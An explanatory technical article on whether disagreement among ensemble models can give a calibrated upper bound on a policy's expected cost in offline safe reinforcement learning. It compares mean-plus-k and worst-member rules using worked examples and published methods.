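# Can ensemble disagreement give a calibrated upper bound on a policy's cost?

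## Costs, budgets and ensembles

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy, a rule that picks an action in every situation, to collect as much reward as possible. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second quantity, cost, and a limit on it. For example, a delivery robot earns reward for delivering parcels and incurs cost for collisions, and its owner wants many deliveries while keeping collisions under some number. In the offline version, the program learns only from a fixed set of recordings of another policy, and nobody may run the new policy until someone has approved it, so approval depends on a prediction of its cost. Engineers often train several models, called an ensemble, and use the disagreement among them to measure how wrong the prediction could be. The question is whether that disagreement can give an upper bound on the true cost that holds as often as its user believes.

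### The constrained decision process

The usual formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build it from a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, a cost function that is never negative, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a distribution of starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The policy cost of a policy π is the expected discounted sum of the costs it incurs in the real environment:

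J_c(π) = E[ c(s₀, a₀) + γ·c(s₁, a₁) + γ²·c(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The expectation E averages over the starting state, the environment's randomness and any randomness in the policy. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those with J_c(π) ≤ d, where d is the budget. (Papers also write the budget as b, κ or l.)

Discounting shrinks later costs. With γ = 0.99, a single cost of 1 after a hundred steps counts for about 0.37, and a cost of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Benchmarks often add up an episode's costs without discounting. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, do so on fifteen tasks from DSRL, a public collection of datasets for offline safe reinforcement learning. They use a budget of 20 for tasks that limit a robot's speed and 25 for tasks in which it navigates around hazards.

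Because J_c is an average, a policy can meet its budget even if some episodes exceed it. For example, if half of a policy's episodes cost 0 and the other half cost 40, its J_c is 20, which is within a budget of 25. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, call this kind of limit on average cost a soft constraint, as opposed to a hard constraint, which forbids a violation at any step.

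### Why somebody has to estimate the cost

With access to the environment, J_c is easy to measure by running the policy many times and averaging the cost. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) gets its reference values this way, using 100 episodes per policy. This is not possible in the offline setting, which *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) defines as one where the algorithm has a static dataset from one or more behaviour policies (whatever controlled the system during recording) and cannot interact with the environment again. In the constrained case, each record holds a state, an action, the resulting reward and cost, and the next state.

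Averaging the recorded costs estimates the cost of the behaviour policy, not the new one. The new policy takes different actions and so reaches different states, and some of these states and actions are out of distribution, meaning that they appear rarely or never in the recordings. Even a policy that only imitates recorded behaviour can drift away from it. On one swimming-robot task, Haroon and Fleming selected training episodes of which only 14.5 percent exceeded the budget of 20, but the policy that imitated them had an average cost of 58.9. Their statistical guarantee can be computed before any policy exists, but it covers only the share of over-budget episodes in the training data. They had to run the policies to bound their expected cost.

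In ordinary supervised learning one can check a constraint by passing the training data through the finished classifier. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, point out that sequential decisions offer no such shortcut: "certifying constraint satisfaction amounts to an off-policy policy evaluation problem". Off-policy evaluation means estimating what one policy would do from the records of another. Their own method, fitted Q evaluation, shows where the difficulty sits:

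1. Start with an arbitrary function Q that assigns a future cost to every state and action.
2. For each record, compute a target: the recorded cost plus γ times Q at the recorded next state, for the action that the *new* policy would take there.
3. Fit Q to these targets by regression, and repeat from step 2 many times.
4. Average Q over the starting states, using the new policy's first actions. The result is the estimate of J_c.

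Step 2 requires the value of an action that may not appear in the data. The regression still returns an estimate, which later rounds use. Kostrikov and Nachum (2020), in *Statistical Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Estimation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, explain that where the data lack a state and action, the estimate depends on a prior assumption about rewards and transitions. In a neural network, the structure and initial values supply this assumption implicitly. Chemingui and colleagues consider off-policy evaluation unstable enough that they designed their training method to avoid it. That helps during training, but whoever approves the finished policy still needs an estimate of its cost.

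### How engineers build an ensemble

An ensemble is a set of M models, called members, that predict the same quantity. The members must differ, or they would all give the same answer. One source of difference is the random starting point of training. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) train every network on the entire dataset, but give each its own random initial weights and random data order. They recommend five members by default.

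The other common source of disagreement between members is resampling, or bootstrapping. Each member trains on its own sample of N records, drawn with replacement from a dataset of N records. Some records are drawn several times and others not at all, so each member sees about 63 percent of the distinct records. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling made their networks worse, which they attribute to the missing data. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) got good results with resampling, also using five members, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. Not every ensemble described as "bootstrapped" uses resampling. Wu and colleagues use the term for networks that all train on the same dataset and differ only in their initial weights.

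Members can predict quite different things:

- **The next state.** Chua and colleagues and Yu and colleagues train models of the environment's dynamics. A cost prediction then comes from a rollout, a sequence of steps simulated inside the learned model.
- **The future cost of one action.** A cost critic estimates the expected discounted cost of taking a given action in a given state and following the policy from there on. Fitted Q evaluation produces one. Wu and colleagues and Guo and colleagues train ensembles of them.
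- **The cost of a whole policy.** Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2016), in *Bootstrapping with Models*, resample entire recorded episodes, fit a model of the environment to each resampled set, simulate the policy in it and average. Each resampled set yields one number for the policy as a whole. Their number is a reward, but the procedure works the same way for cost.

Ensemble members disagree directly about J_c only if each one estimates it for a whole policy. Disagreement about a next state or a single action must be propagated through many steps before it can be used to judge whether the policy stays within budget.

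Practitioners mostly turn the members' predictions into an upper bound by adding a multiple of the disagreement to the mean, as Wu and colleagues do, or by taking the highest prediction. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the highest prediction from four cost critics and describes this as a heuristic.

### Spread, noise and missing data

Write the members' predictions as x₁ to x_M and their mean as m. The spread is their standard deviation, with division by M:

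s = √( ((x₁ − m)² + … + (x_M − m)²) / M )

The cost error is J_c − m, the true cost minus the mean prediction. It is positive when the ensemble underestimates the cost. Underestimates are the dangerous errors, and they are also the likely ones when an optimiser chooses the policy. Suppose many candidate policies all truly cost 24 and the estimates scatter evenly around 24. A search for low-cost policies will pick one whose estimate happens to be low. Wu and colleagues give this argument and confirm it in experiments with a standard method, where the estimated costs fell well below the measured ones.

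The spread can be computed from the predictions alone, but computing the cost error requires the true cost. Ensembles are used in the hope that the spread indicates the size of the error, and whether it does depends on the kind of uncertainty present. Chua and colleagues distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which is noise in the environment itself, such as a wheel that sometimes slips, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data to determine how the environment works. Only epistemic uncertainty is a reason to doubt an estimate of J_c, since J_c already averages over the noise. If a bridge costs the robot 60 on half its crossings and nothing on the rest, the expected cost is 30. With enough recorded crossings, every member can predict 30 with a spread near zero, even though each crossing costs either 0 or 60.

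For dynamics models, Chua and colleagues describe a way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty by using a single member for the whole of each simulated rollout, then comparing rollouts within and between members. They do this for predicted states, but the same arithmetic works for cost. Suppose half of one member's rollouts cost 10 and half cost 30, while half of a second member's cost 14 and half cost 34. The variance within each member is 100, which is noise. The two means are 20 and 24, so the variance between members is 4 and the spread is 2. Pooling all the rollouts would give a variance of 104, without showing how much of it is noise. With only a handful of rollouts per member, chance differences between the means would also add to the spread. According to *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), ensembles often mix the two kinds of uncertainty in practice.

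More data should shrink epistemic uncertainty, and Chua and colleagues expect it to vanish in the limit of infinite data. But *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* notes that, in the offline setting, it can persist even in large datasets when the behaviour policy is biased. For example, if the recorded policy always avoided the bridge, more records from it would add no information about the bridge.

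### Coverage and calibration

Imagine collecting the dataset again from scratch, retraining the ensemble and recomputing the upper bound, many times over. The coverage of the bound is the fraction of these repetitions in which it is at least the true cost. If the policy itself comes out of the data, it changes with each repetition too, and each bound has to be compared with the cost of its own policy. Coverage therefore belongs to the procedure. A single bound from a single dataset is either high enough or too low. (The literature also uses "coverage" for how much of the environment a dataset contains, which is a different thing.)

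Hanna and colleagues describe the usual target for rewards as a lower bound that is correct with probability at least 1 − δ, for a δ chosen in advance. For costs, the target is an upper bound. If δ = 0.05, this bound should fall below the true cost in at most one repetition out of twenty.

A bound is calibrated when its actual coverage matches the stated figure. High coverage alone is easy to achieve. If no step can cost more than 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, then 100 is an upper bound on every policy's cost. That bound has 100 percent coverage, but using it with a budget of 25 would rule out every policy. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues treat accuracy and calibration as separate properties, because calibration compares stated probabilities with long-run frequencies, and a model can predict well while misjudging how often it will be wrong.

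### Ranking and scale

An ensemble's spread can have the right ranking, with larger spreads going with larger errors, and still have the wrong scale, meaning that the spreads are too large or too small. Suppose three policies have spreads of 1, 2 and 3 and cost errors of 5, 10 and 15. The ranking is perfect, but each spread is only a fifth of the error. The common measure of ranking, Spearman's rank correlation, correlates the values' places in the order instead of the values themselves, so it would be 1 here, and dividing every spread by a hundred would not change it.

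The same distinction applies to cost estimates. Much of the field's testing checks only whether estimates put policies in the right order, which is sensible when the goal is to choose the best of several. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a paper about healthcare, omits the mean squared error of its estimates on the ground that they need only correlate well with true performance. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports both rank correlation and absolute error, the distance between estimate and truth, but notes that absolute error does not measure ranking directly. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cautions that deploying a policy in the real world may still require an absolute measure of its quality, to judge the cost and danger.

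Ranking policies correctly by cost is not enough to tell which ones meet a fixed budget. Suppose three policies have true costs of 24, 30 and 36, and estimated costs of 16, 20 and 24. The estimates rank the policies correctly, but all three are under a budget of 25, while two of the true costs exceed it.

Wu and colleagues describe how such an error affects training. Methods like theirs put a penalty weight on cost, raising it when the estimated cost is over budget and lowering it when the estimate is under. If the estimate is 20, the budget 25 and the true cost 30, the update lowers the penalty weight even though the policy is over budget. Even a small error can put a cost estimate on the wrong side of the budget, whereas a reward estimate can be far off and still improve the policy, as long as it gives better actions higher values.

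### Five predictions and a hazard

In a made-up example, the delivery robot has a new policy and a budget of 25. Five ensemble members predict total costs of 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 for the policy, with a mean of 20. The squared distances from the mean are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, which average 2, so the spread is √2, or about 1.41.

The true cost is 30. The policy used to record the data always drove around a loading ramp, but the new policy uses it. Collisions on the ramp add 10 to the expected cost, and the records contain none, so the five ensemble members could not learn about them. The cost error is 30 − 20 = 10.

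| Quantity | Value | Known before the robot runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Budget d | 25 | yes |
| Members' predictions | 18, 19, 20, 21, 22 | yes |
| Mean | 20 | yes |
| Spread s | 1.41 | yes |
| Policy cost J_c | 30 | no |
| Cost error | 10 | no |

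## The two rules for turning spread into an upper bound

The robot's owner needs a single number to compare with the budget of 25. The mean-plus-k rule adds a multiple of the spread to the mean prediction:

U_k = m + k·s

Here k is a positive number that the engineer chooses. The worst-member rule takes the highest prediction:

U_max = max(x₁, …, x_M)

Under either rule, a policy passes if its upper bound is no higher than the budget d.

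In the robot example, the mean is 20 and the spread is 1.41. With k = 2, the mean-plus-k rule gives 20 + 2 × 1.41 = 22.8. The worst-member rule gives 22. Both bounds are below the budget of 25, so an owner who trusted either one would approve a policy whose true cost is 30. Raising k above about 3.5 would have put the mean-plus-k bound over budget, and k ≈ 7.1 would have brought it up to the true cost. But nothing in the five predictions indicates that k should be so large. The worst-member rule has no k to raise, and its bound can never exceed the highest prediction.

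### How far apart the two bounds can be

Whenever the members disagree at all, the worst-member rule gives the same bound as the mean-plus-k rule for one particular k, namely (U_max − m)/s. For the robot this is 2/1.41, or 1.41. The multiple changes from one set of predictions to the next, but it has limits. The upper limit is Samuelson's inequality, named after the economist Paul Samuelson:

U_max ≤ m + s·√(M − 1)

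To prove the bound, let D be the distance from the mean up to the highest prediction. Deviations from a mean add up to zero, so the deviations of the other M − 1 members add up to −D. The sum of their squares is smallest when each deviation is −D/(M − 1), which makes the sum D²/(M − 1). The squares of all M deviations add up to M·s², so M·s² ≥ D² + D²/(M − 1) = D²·M/(M − 1). Dividing by M and taking the square root gives D ≤ s·√(M − 1).

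With five members, √(M − 1) is 2, so the mean-plus-k rule with k = 2 always gives a bound at least as high as the worst-member rule does. The two bounds are equal when four members predict the same cost and the fifth predicts a higher one. For example, predictions of 19, 19, 19, 19 and 24 have a mean of 20 and a spread of 2, and both bounds are 24.

This ordering can fail with six or more members. Suppose nine members out of ten predict 19 and the tenth predicts 27. The mean is 19.8 and the spread is 2.4, so k = 2 gives a bound of 24.6, and the policy meets a budget of 25. The worst-member rule gives a bound of 27, so the policy exceeds the budget.

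The highest prediction is also always at least s/√(M − 1) above the mean, with equality when one member predicts a low cost and all the others predict the same higher cost. With five members, this minimum is half the spread, so a k of 0.5 or less is never more cautious than the worst-member rule. For k between 0.5 and 2, which rule is more cautious depends on the predictions.

The rules also treat low predictions differently. Suppose four members predict 20 and the fifth predicts 10. The mean falls to 18, but the spread is 4, so k = 2 gives a bound of 26. The policy fails a budget of 25 although no member predicts more than 20. The worst-member rule keeps the bound at 20. A low outlier may also be a sign of missing data, which is a reason to accept the higher bound. But an upper bound only has to protect against underestimates, and the spread measures disagreement in both directions.

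Anyone comparing values of k between implementations should also check whether each one divides by M or M − 1 when computing the standard deviation. For the robot, using M − 1 instead of M raises the spread from 1.41 to 1.58 and the k = 2 bound from 22.8 to 23.2.

### Why the number of members sets the caution of the worst-member rule

The limits give the range of possible values. To estimate a typical value, we can assume that the members' predictions are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The expected maximum is then about 1.16σ above the distribution's mean for five members and about 1.54σ above it for ten.

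These multiples apply to σ, which nobody observes, and the spread s of a few draws tends to be smaller. With five draws, s averages 0.84σ if it is calculated by dividing by M, so the highest of five predictions is on average 1.38 observed spreads above the mean, close to the robot's 1.41. The table shows which k would give the same bound as the worst-member rule for ensembles of different sizes.

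| Members M | Lowest possible k | Average k, normal draws | Highest possible k | Expected maximum, normal draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.56σ |
| 4 | 0.58 | 1.29 | 1.73 | 1.03σ |
| 5 | 0.50 | 1.38 | 2.00 | 1.16σ |
| 6 | 0.45 | 1.46 | 2.24 | 1.27σ |
| 10 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 3.00 | 1.54σ |
| 100 | 0.10 | 2.53 | 9.95 | 2.51σ |

With two members, the rules are identical at k = 1, because the higher of two numbers is always one spread above their mean. With more members, the worst-member rule becomes more cautious, because adding a member can raise the maximum but never lower it. Training ten members instead of five raises this bound by 0.38σ on average, even though the recorded data are the same. By contrast, the mean and the spread converge as M grows, so the bound m + k·s does too.

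In the worst-member rule, M sets how cautious the bound is, as k does in the other rule. This is easy to overlook because choosing M looks like a decision about computing time. Adding members is also an inefficient way to make the bound more cautious. Under the normal assumption, the average multiple reaches 2 only at about 23 members, and only about 2.5 at a hundred.

Researchers working on rewards have used this relationship deliberately, with the signs reversed because the cautious choice for a reward is the lowest prediction. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (2021) extends a standard algorithm, which takes the lower of two reward critics' predictions, to N critics. The paper approximates the expected minimum of N normal draws as the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, where the multiple depends only on N. *Q-Ensemble for Offline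 RL* (2022) uses the same approximation to interpret the ensemble minimum as a lower confidence bound.

The 2021 method also adds a term to the training objective that pushes the critics to differ more, which allows a much smaller N. This is a reasonable way to get a cautious policy, since the margin is a multiplier times the spread and increasing either one widens it. But it makes the spread harder to interpret as a measurement, because changing the training objective can enlarge the spread while the data stay the same.

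Neither formula includes a coverage level. We could calculate the coverage if the true cost were another draw from the distribution that produced the members' predictions, but the training procedure does not guarantee this.

### The mean-plus-k rule on cost critics

Wu and colleagues applied the mean-plus-k rule to cost in 2024. Their cost critics differed only in their initial weights, and they added the margin to counteract the underestimation caused by searching for low estimated costs. They point out that this bias can accumulate, because a critic learns from predictions about the next step that are already too low. If the choice at each step contributed an error of −1 and the discount factor were 0.99, the accumulated error would approach −99.

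With the margin in place, the algorithm minimises m + k·s instead of m. This raises the estimated cost of actions on which the critics disagree, so the policy learns to avoid them. To test this, Wu and colleagues ran a standard algorithm on two simulated tasks, once with the plain estimate and once with the upper bound at k = 2. During training, they compared each estimate with the cost measured in 100 real episodes. The policy trained with the plain estimate satisfied its constraint poorly, while the estimate with the margin was mostly above the measured cost. The paper calls this an approximate upper bound that holds "with high confidence".

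The comparison is good evidence that the margin removes much of the underestimation. It doesn't show what percentage "high confidence" means, because a curve of average differences can't show how often the bound holds. For example, a bound that was 10 too high in half of all training runs and 4 too low in the other half would be 3 too high on average but have a coverage of only 50 percent.

The bound also visibly failed on one navigation task, PointButton2, where it did not exceed the measured cost early in training. Wu and colleagues attribute this to that task's sparse costs, which make the critics harder to train. Sparse costs are common in safety problems, and the robot's ramp is an extreme case, with no recorded collisions.

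Wu and colleagues used k = 0.5 in their main experiments on every task except one, where they used 0.8. They trained four critics for the locomotion tasks and six for the navigation tasks. With four critics, the highest prediction is always at least 0.58 spreads above the mean, so a margin of 0.5 spreads is less cautious than taking the highest prediction. In the robot example, k = 0.5 would give a bound of 20.7.

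In experiments with different values of k, policies trained with k = 0 violated the constraint much more often, and on two tasks they never settled within the budget. Larger values generally lowered the cost, but a k that was too large held back the reward. A k of 0.5 is therefore a value at which training produced good policies, and the paper does not derive it from a target such as 95 percent coverage. The comparison relied on running policies in the environment, so in the offline setting one would have to tune k on held-out outcomes instead.

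The number of critics mattered less. Adding critics generally lowered the cost, slightly on two simpler tasks and more clearly on a harder one. This is consistent with how the bound is calculated, because extra critics make the estimate of the spread more precise but don't steadily raise the bound, whereas under the worst-member rule they would.

These results are hard to carry over to the robot, mainly because the method of Wu and colleagues keeps collecting data. As the policy settles, new records accumulate in the situations it reaches, the critics' disagreement there shrinks towards zero, and the bound moves towards the measured cost. If the policy drove over the ramp, the collisions would soon appear in the data. Wu and colleagues leave fully offline learning to future work.

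Their advertising experiment comes closer. A bidding policy had to meet advertisers' targets for return on investment, and the platform allowed updates to it only once a week, after collecting 51.2 million records. In the fourth week, the policy brought in more than twice the payments of the best of four other methods. It still missed the targets at a rate of 17.3 percent, though the other methods' rates were higher, at 19.5 to 23.1 percent.

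### The same rule without new data

In 2025, Guo and colleagues applied the mean-plus-k rule in a fully offline method. They train four cost critics and set k = 2, four times the value Wu and colleagues used in their main experiments. With four critics, the highest prediction can be at most 1.73 spreads above the mean, so this bound exceeds the highest prediction whenever the critics disagree.

The bound steers the training by determining what each update optimises:

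1. Compute the mean-plus-k bound for individual states and actions, and average it.
2. If the average is clearly below the budget, update the policy to increase the reward.
3. If it is clearly above the budget, update the policy to reduce the cost.
4. If it is close to the budget, combine the two updates in a way that removes the conflict between them.

"Close" initially means within 20 percent of the budget, and this zone shrinks as training goes on.

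The average in step 1 is an indirect estimate of J_c. In the offline setting, Guo and colleagues sample states from the whole dataset and assume that these resemble the starting states. They then convert the discounted value into a cost per episode by multiplying it by (1 − γ) and the episode length. With their settings of γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps per episode, this factor is 10, so an error of 0.5 in the critics' average becomes an error of 5 in the episode cost, half the budget of 10 in their main experiments.

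On four tasks that limit a simulated robot's speed, the resulting policies had normalised costs between 0.00 and 0.89, where a value below 1 is within budget. Each of the six comparison methods exceeded the budget on at least one task, and plain imitation of the data exceeded it on all four, with costs from 4.4 to 19.0.

How much the margin contributed to this success is unclear, because two other parts of the method also lower the risk. A penalty keeps the policy close to the recorded one, and the critics' training objective pushes their cost estimates upwards. The experiments vary the budget and the strength of the penalty, but not k. A low measured cost also doesn't test the bound, because a policy can stay within the budget even when its true cost is above the bound. The paper does not report how the bound compared with the measured cost.

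The paper does prove an upper bound on cost, but the spread plays no part in it. The proof assumes that the learned policy stays close to the recorded one in every state, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The learned policy's cost is then at most the recorded policy's cost plus

(c_max + γ·ε_adv)·√(2ε) / (1 − γ)²

where c_max is the largest cost of a single step, ε is the largest divergence and ε_adv is a term for how the recorded policy's actions compare with the new policy's. Take c_max = 1, γ = 0.99, a small divergence of 0.01 and ε_adv = 0. The addition comes to about 1,414, whereas no policy in such an environment can cost more than 100. The proven bound is valid, but at these values it is useless for approving a policy. The bound from the spread is tight enough to use, and nobody has proved it.

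Caution can also keep a policy from exploring. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, observed a cautious policy that got stuck in a maze because it overestimated the cost of the long, safe path. To encourage exploration, they subtract a multiple of the spread from the mean of their cost critics instead of adding it. Their critics also differ only in their initial weights. Designers therefore use the same kind of disagreement to set either a lower or an upper bound, depending on what they want the policy to do.

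### The highest of four critics

*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* directly tests the worst-member rule against the plain mean. Its policy adapts to a new task by reading the record of its earlier episodes, while its parameters stay fixed. For each candidate action, a "shield" compares the highest remaining cost predicted by any of four critics with the remaining budget. If the prediction is higher, the shield multiplies the action's weight by a factor that shrinks exponentially with the excess, which makes the action less likely. An excess of 2 cuts the weight to about 14 percent of its original value.

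The test checks whether, at each step, the predicted cost of the current action is at least the cost incurred at that step plus the predicted cost from the next state onwards. The first prediction would be an upper bound on an episode's total cost if this condition held without discounting at every step, the next state were predicted accurately, and the policy always took the candidate with the lowest predicted cost. This follows from adding up the steps. The test used a discounted version of the condition in five environments, once with the highest of the four critics' predictions and once with their mean. It also measured the average shortfall, which is how far the prediction fell below the required value, counting steps that met the condition as zero. The units of the shortfall differ between environments, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

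| Environment | Steps meeting the condition, mean | Steps meeting the condition, maximum | Shortfall, mean | Shortfall, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDarkRoom (grid world) | 66.7% | 72.2% | 169.0 | 67.2 |
| Point (navigation) | 93.2% | 89.8% | 0.053 | 0.248 |
| Car (navigation) | 78.6% | 89.8% | 11.0 | 0.104 |
| HalfCheetah (speed limit) | 72.8% | 70.5% | 0.257 | 0.386 |
| Ant (speed limit) | 88.6% | 89.9% | 1.089 | 0.719 |

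The maximum met the condition on 70.5 to 89.9 percent of steps. It did better than the mean in three environments, by a wide margin in Car, and worse in Point and HalfCheetah. The maximum can do worse even though the highest of four predictions is never below their mean, because the condition has a prediction on both sides and taking the maximum raises both.

Suppose all four critics predict a remaining cost of 10 for the current action, which then incurs a cost of 1. For the next state, they predict 6, 8, 8 and 10. The condition holds with the mean, since 10 ≥ 1 + 8, but fails with the maximum, since 10 < 1 + 10. The condition is harder to satisfy with the maximum whenever the critics agree about the current action but disagree about the next state, as they might when a policy is about to enter unfamiliar states.

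Even at the better figures, the condition fails at about eight of the 75 steps in a Point episode (89.8 percent) and about 59 of the 200 steps in a HalfCheetah episode (70.5 percent). The shortfalls can accumulate, because the paper's bound on an episode's cost sums them over all steps. These percentages are also shares of steps, so they don't measure coverage, which is the share of repetitions of the whole procedure in which the bound holds.

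The shielded policies behaved more safely in tests. In SafeDarkRoom, adding a shield to the same kind of policy lowered the average cost from 1.66 to 0.87 and raised the reward. In HalfCheetah, it lowered the cost by 81 percent and the reward by 39 percent. Across the budgets tested, the average cost exceeded the budget only when the budget was near zero. These results are for deployments about as long as the training sequences. When the Point policy ran for 100 episodes, although its training sequences covered only about 20, its cost rose from 1.7 to 11.5 per episode. The paper states that its analysis does not certify the safety of the running system.

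Adding critics also did not always reduce the cost. In SafeDarkRoom, the average cost was 1.24 with one critic, 1.36 with two and 0.92 with four. A larger ensemble tends to have a higher maximum, but the whole system was retrained for each ensemble size, so the policy and the critics also changed.

Finally, the deployed shield is less cautious than the maximum alone would make it. It multiplies the remaining budget by 1.25 or 1.5, depending on the environment, before comparing it with the predictions. For the delivery robot, a factor of 1.25 would let a highest prediction of 22 pass with a budget of 17.6, which is less than the members' mean prediction of 20.

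## From one-step disagreement to the cost of a whole policy

A budget limits a policy's total cost, but the dynamics models in an ensemble disagree in their predictions of single steps, such as where the robot will be a moment from now. Many methods use this disagreement to add a penalty to each step's cost, and rely on the penalties adding up to a sufficient margin. An exact formula relates single-step errors to the error in the total cost and shows how large the penalties would have to be.

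### How one wrong step changes the total

The formula needs some notation:

- T(s, a) is the real distribution of the next state after action a in state s, and T̂(s, a) is the learned model's version of it.
- J_c(π) is the cost of policy π in the real environment, as before, and Ĵ_c(π) is its cost inside the model.
- V(s) is the expected discounted cost of following π from state s onwards in the *real* environment.

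Assume that the cost function c is known, so that only the transitions can be wrong. The derivation, which Yu and colleagues give for rewards, runs the policy partly in the model and partly in reality:

1. Let W_j be the expected discounted cost when the first j transitions come from the model and all later ones from the real environment. Then W₀ is J_c(π). As j grows, W_j approaches Ĵ_c(π), because discounting makes the remaining real steps negligible.
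2. Compare W_j with W_{j+1}. Both use the model for the first j transitions, so they reach the same distribution of states s_j and actions a_j at the same cost. Only the next transition differs: W_j takes it from reality and W_{j+1} from the model. After that both follow reality, so the remaining expected cost is V of wherever they landed.
3. The difference W_j − W_{j+1} is therefore γ^{j+1} times the average of g(s_j, a_j), where g(s, a) is the mean of V over next states drawn from T(s, a), minus the mean of V over next states drawn from T̂(s, a).
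4. Add up these differences for every j. Each intermediate W appears once with a plus and once with a minus, which leaves W₀ minus the limit.

The result is

J_c(π) − Ĵ_c(π) = γ · E_model[ g(s₀, a₀) + γ·g(s₁, a₁) + γ²·g(s₂, a₂) + … ]

where E_model averages over the states and actions that the policy meets inside the model. This is the telescoping lemma. The bounds that people derive from it go by the name of simulation lemma, which Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace to work by Kearns and Singh in 2002.

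The function g is the error in expected future cost caused by one wrong transition, and it is positive where the model underestimates that cost. Suppose the delivery robot's model is right everywhere except at the loading ramp, where the 20th transition of every run is wrong. The model predicts a clear passage, but collisions there raise the expected future cost by 12.2. With γ = 0.99, this one transition contributes 0.99²⁰ × 12.2 ≈ 10, which is the whole error in the robot's predicted cost.

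The average runs over the model's states, which an engineer can simulate. But g contains V, the real future cost, which nobody has.

### A valid bound, given a valid u

To get a usable bound, we replace g with something that doesn't involve V. If the cost of each step is between 0 and c_max, V lies between 0 and c_max/(1 − γ). The total variation distance D between T(s, a) and T̂(s, a) is the share of probability that the model puts in the wrong place. Moving that share can change the mean of V by at most D·c_max/(1 − γ).

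Now suppose that a function u(s, a) is at least as large as this distance everywhere the policy goes in the model. Then

J_c(π) ≤ E_model[ Σ γᵗ·( c(s_t, a_t) + λ·u(s_t, a_t) ) ], with λ = γ·c_max/(1 − γ)

Yu and colleagues call such a u an admissible error estimator. (Their definition requires it to hold for every state and action, though the proof only uses those that the policy meets in the model. They also work with rewards, which can be negative. V then has twice the range, so with the usual definition of total variation λ should be twice what their formula gives.)

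The theorem concerns the policy that maximises the model's reward minus λ·u. This policy's true reward is at least that of any other policy π, minus 2λ times the u that π accumulates. One λ covers the model's possible error about π, and the second covers the penalty itself. The model should be accurate where the recorded policy goes, so the new policy should do roughly as well as the recorded one or better.

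For a cost budget d, the inequality matters more than the theorem, because it means that if the penalised cost inside the model is at most d, the true cost is too. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021) proves the version for costs. Both proofs assume an admissible u, and neither shows that an ensemble supplies one. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026), which covers datasets with few or no unsafe records, similarly assumes that the real transition lies within the ensemble's predictions for every state and action.

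### A margin of 99 on a scale of 100

Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, the discount factor is 0.99, and the model misplaces only 1 percent of the probability at every step. Then λ is 0.99/0.01 = 99. Even if u matches the true error of 0.01 exactly, the penalty adds 0.99 to the cost of every step, and the discounted sum of these penalties is 0.99 × 100 = 99. No policy in this environment can cost more than 100, so a bound with this margin is almost uninformative.

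The margin is γ·c_max·u/(1 − γ)², which includes the square of the horizon 1/(1 − γ) because a wrong transition can happen at any step and can affect every step after it. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this as a quadratic dependence on the effective horizon. With γ = 0.9, the same 1 percent error gives a margin of 0.9 on a scale of 10, which might be acceptable.

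Part of the 99 is an artefact of the proof. Lobel and Parr point out that the standard argument charges for a fresh 1 percent of misplaced probability at every step, even after the total has passed 100 percent. They track the overlap between the real and simulated distributions instead. After 100 steps the standard count has reached 100 percent misplaced, but at least 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent, must still overlap. Their bound for this example is

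1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ·(1 − 0.01)) = 100 − 50.3 = 49.7

No smaller bound is possible from the same information, as adapting their construction to costs shows. In the model, the robot stays in a harmless state forever, so its cost is 0. In reality, it has a 1 percent chance at each step of falling into a state that costs 1 at every step from then on, so its true cost is 49.7.

So even the best worst-case margin is about twice the robot's budget of 25. The robot's mean prediction is 20, so the margin can be at most 5 if the total is to stay within budget. Guaranteeing a margin that small would require a model that misplaces at most about 1/2,000 of the probability at each step.

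### The penalties that people use

The practical version of MOPO, the method of Yu and colleagues, loses the guarantee because it uses an estimator, u, that they say "lacks theoretical guarantees". Each ensemble member predicts a mean and a standard deviation for the next state and reward, and u is the largest of the predicted standard deviations. It does not compare the members' means, so it is not a spread in the sense used so far. Noise in the environment alone can make u large, while five members could predict different next states and all have small standard deviations. Yu and colleagues also tried a penalty based on disagreement between the means, which did about as well on standard tasks and worse on tasks far from the data.

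The multiplier λ became a setting to tune. Yu and colleagues used values from 0.5 to 5 on the standard benchmark and mostly chose them by the policy's final performance, which requires running the policy. At a discount of 0.99, the formula would give a λ of 99 times the largest reward. This value can't be compared directly with the tuned ones, because u is a probability in the theory and a distance between states in practice, and the theory gives no way to convert one into the other. Yu and colleagues advise a larger λ if the heuristic underestimates the true error and a smaller one if it overestimates it, but an engineer with only recorded data can't easily tell which it does.

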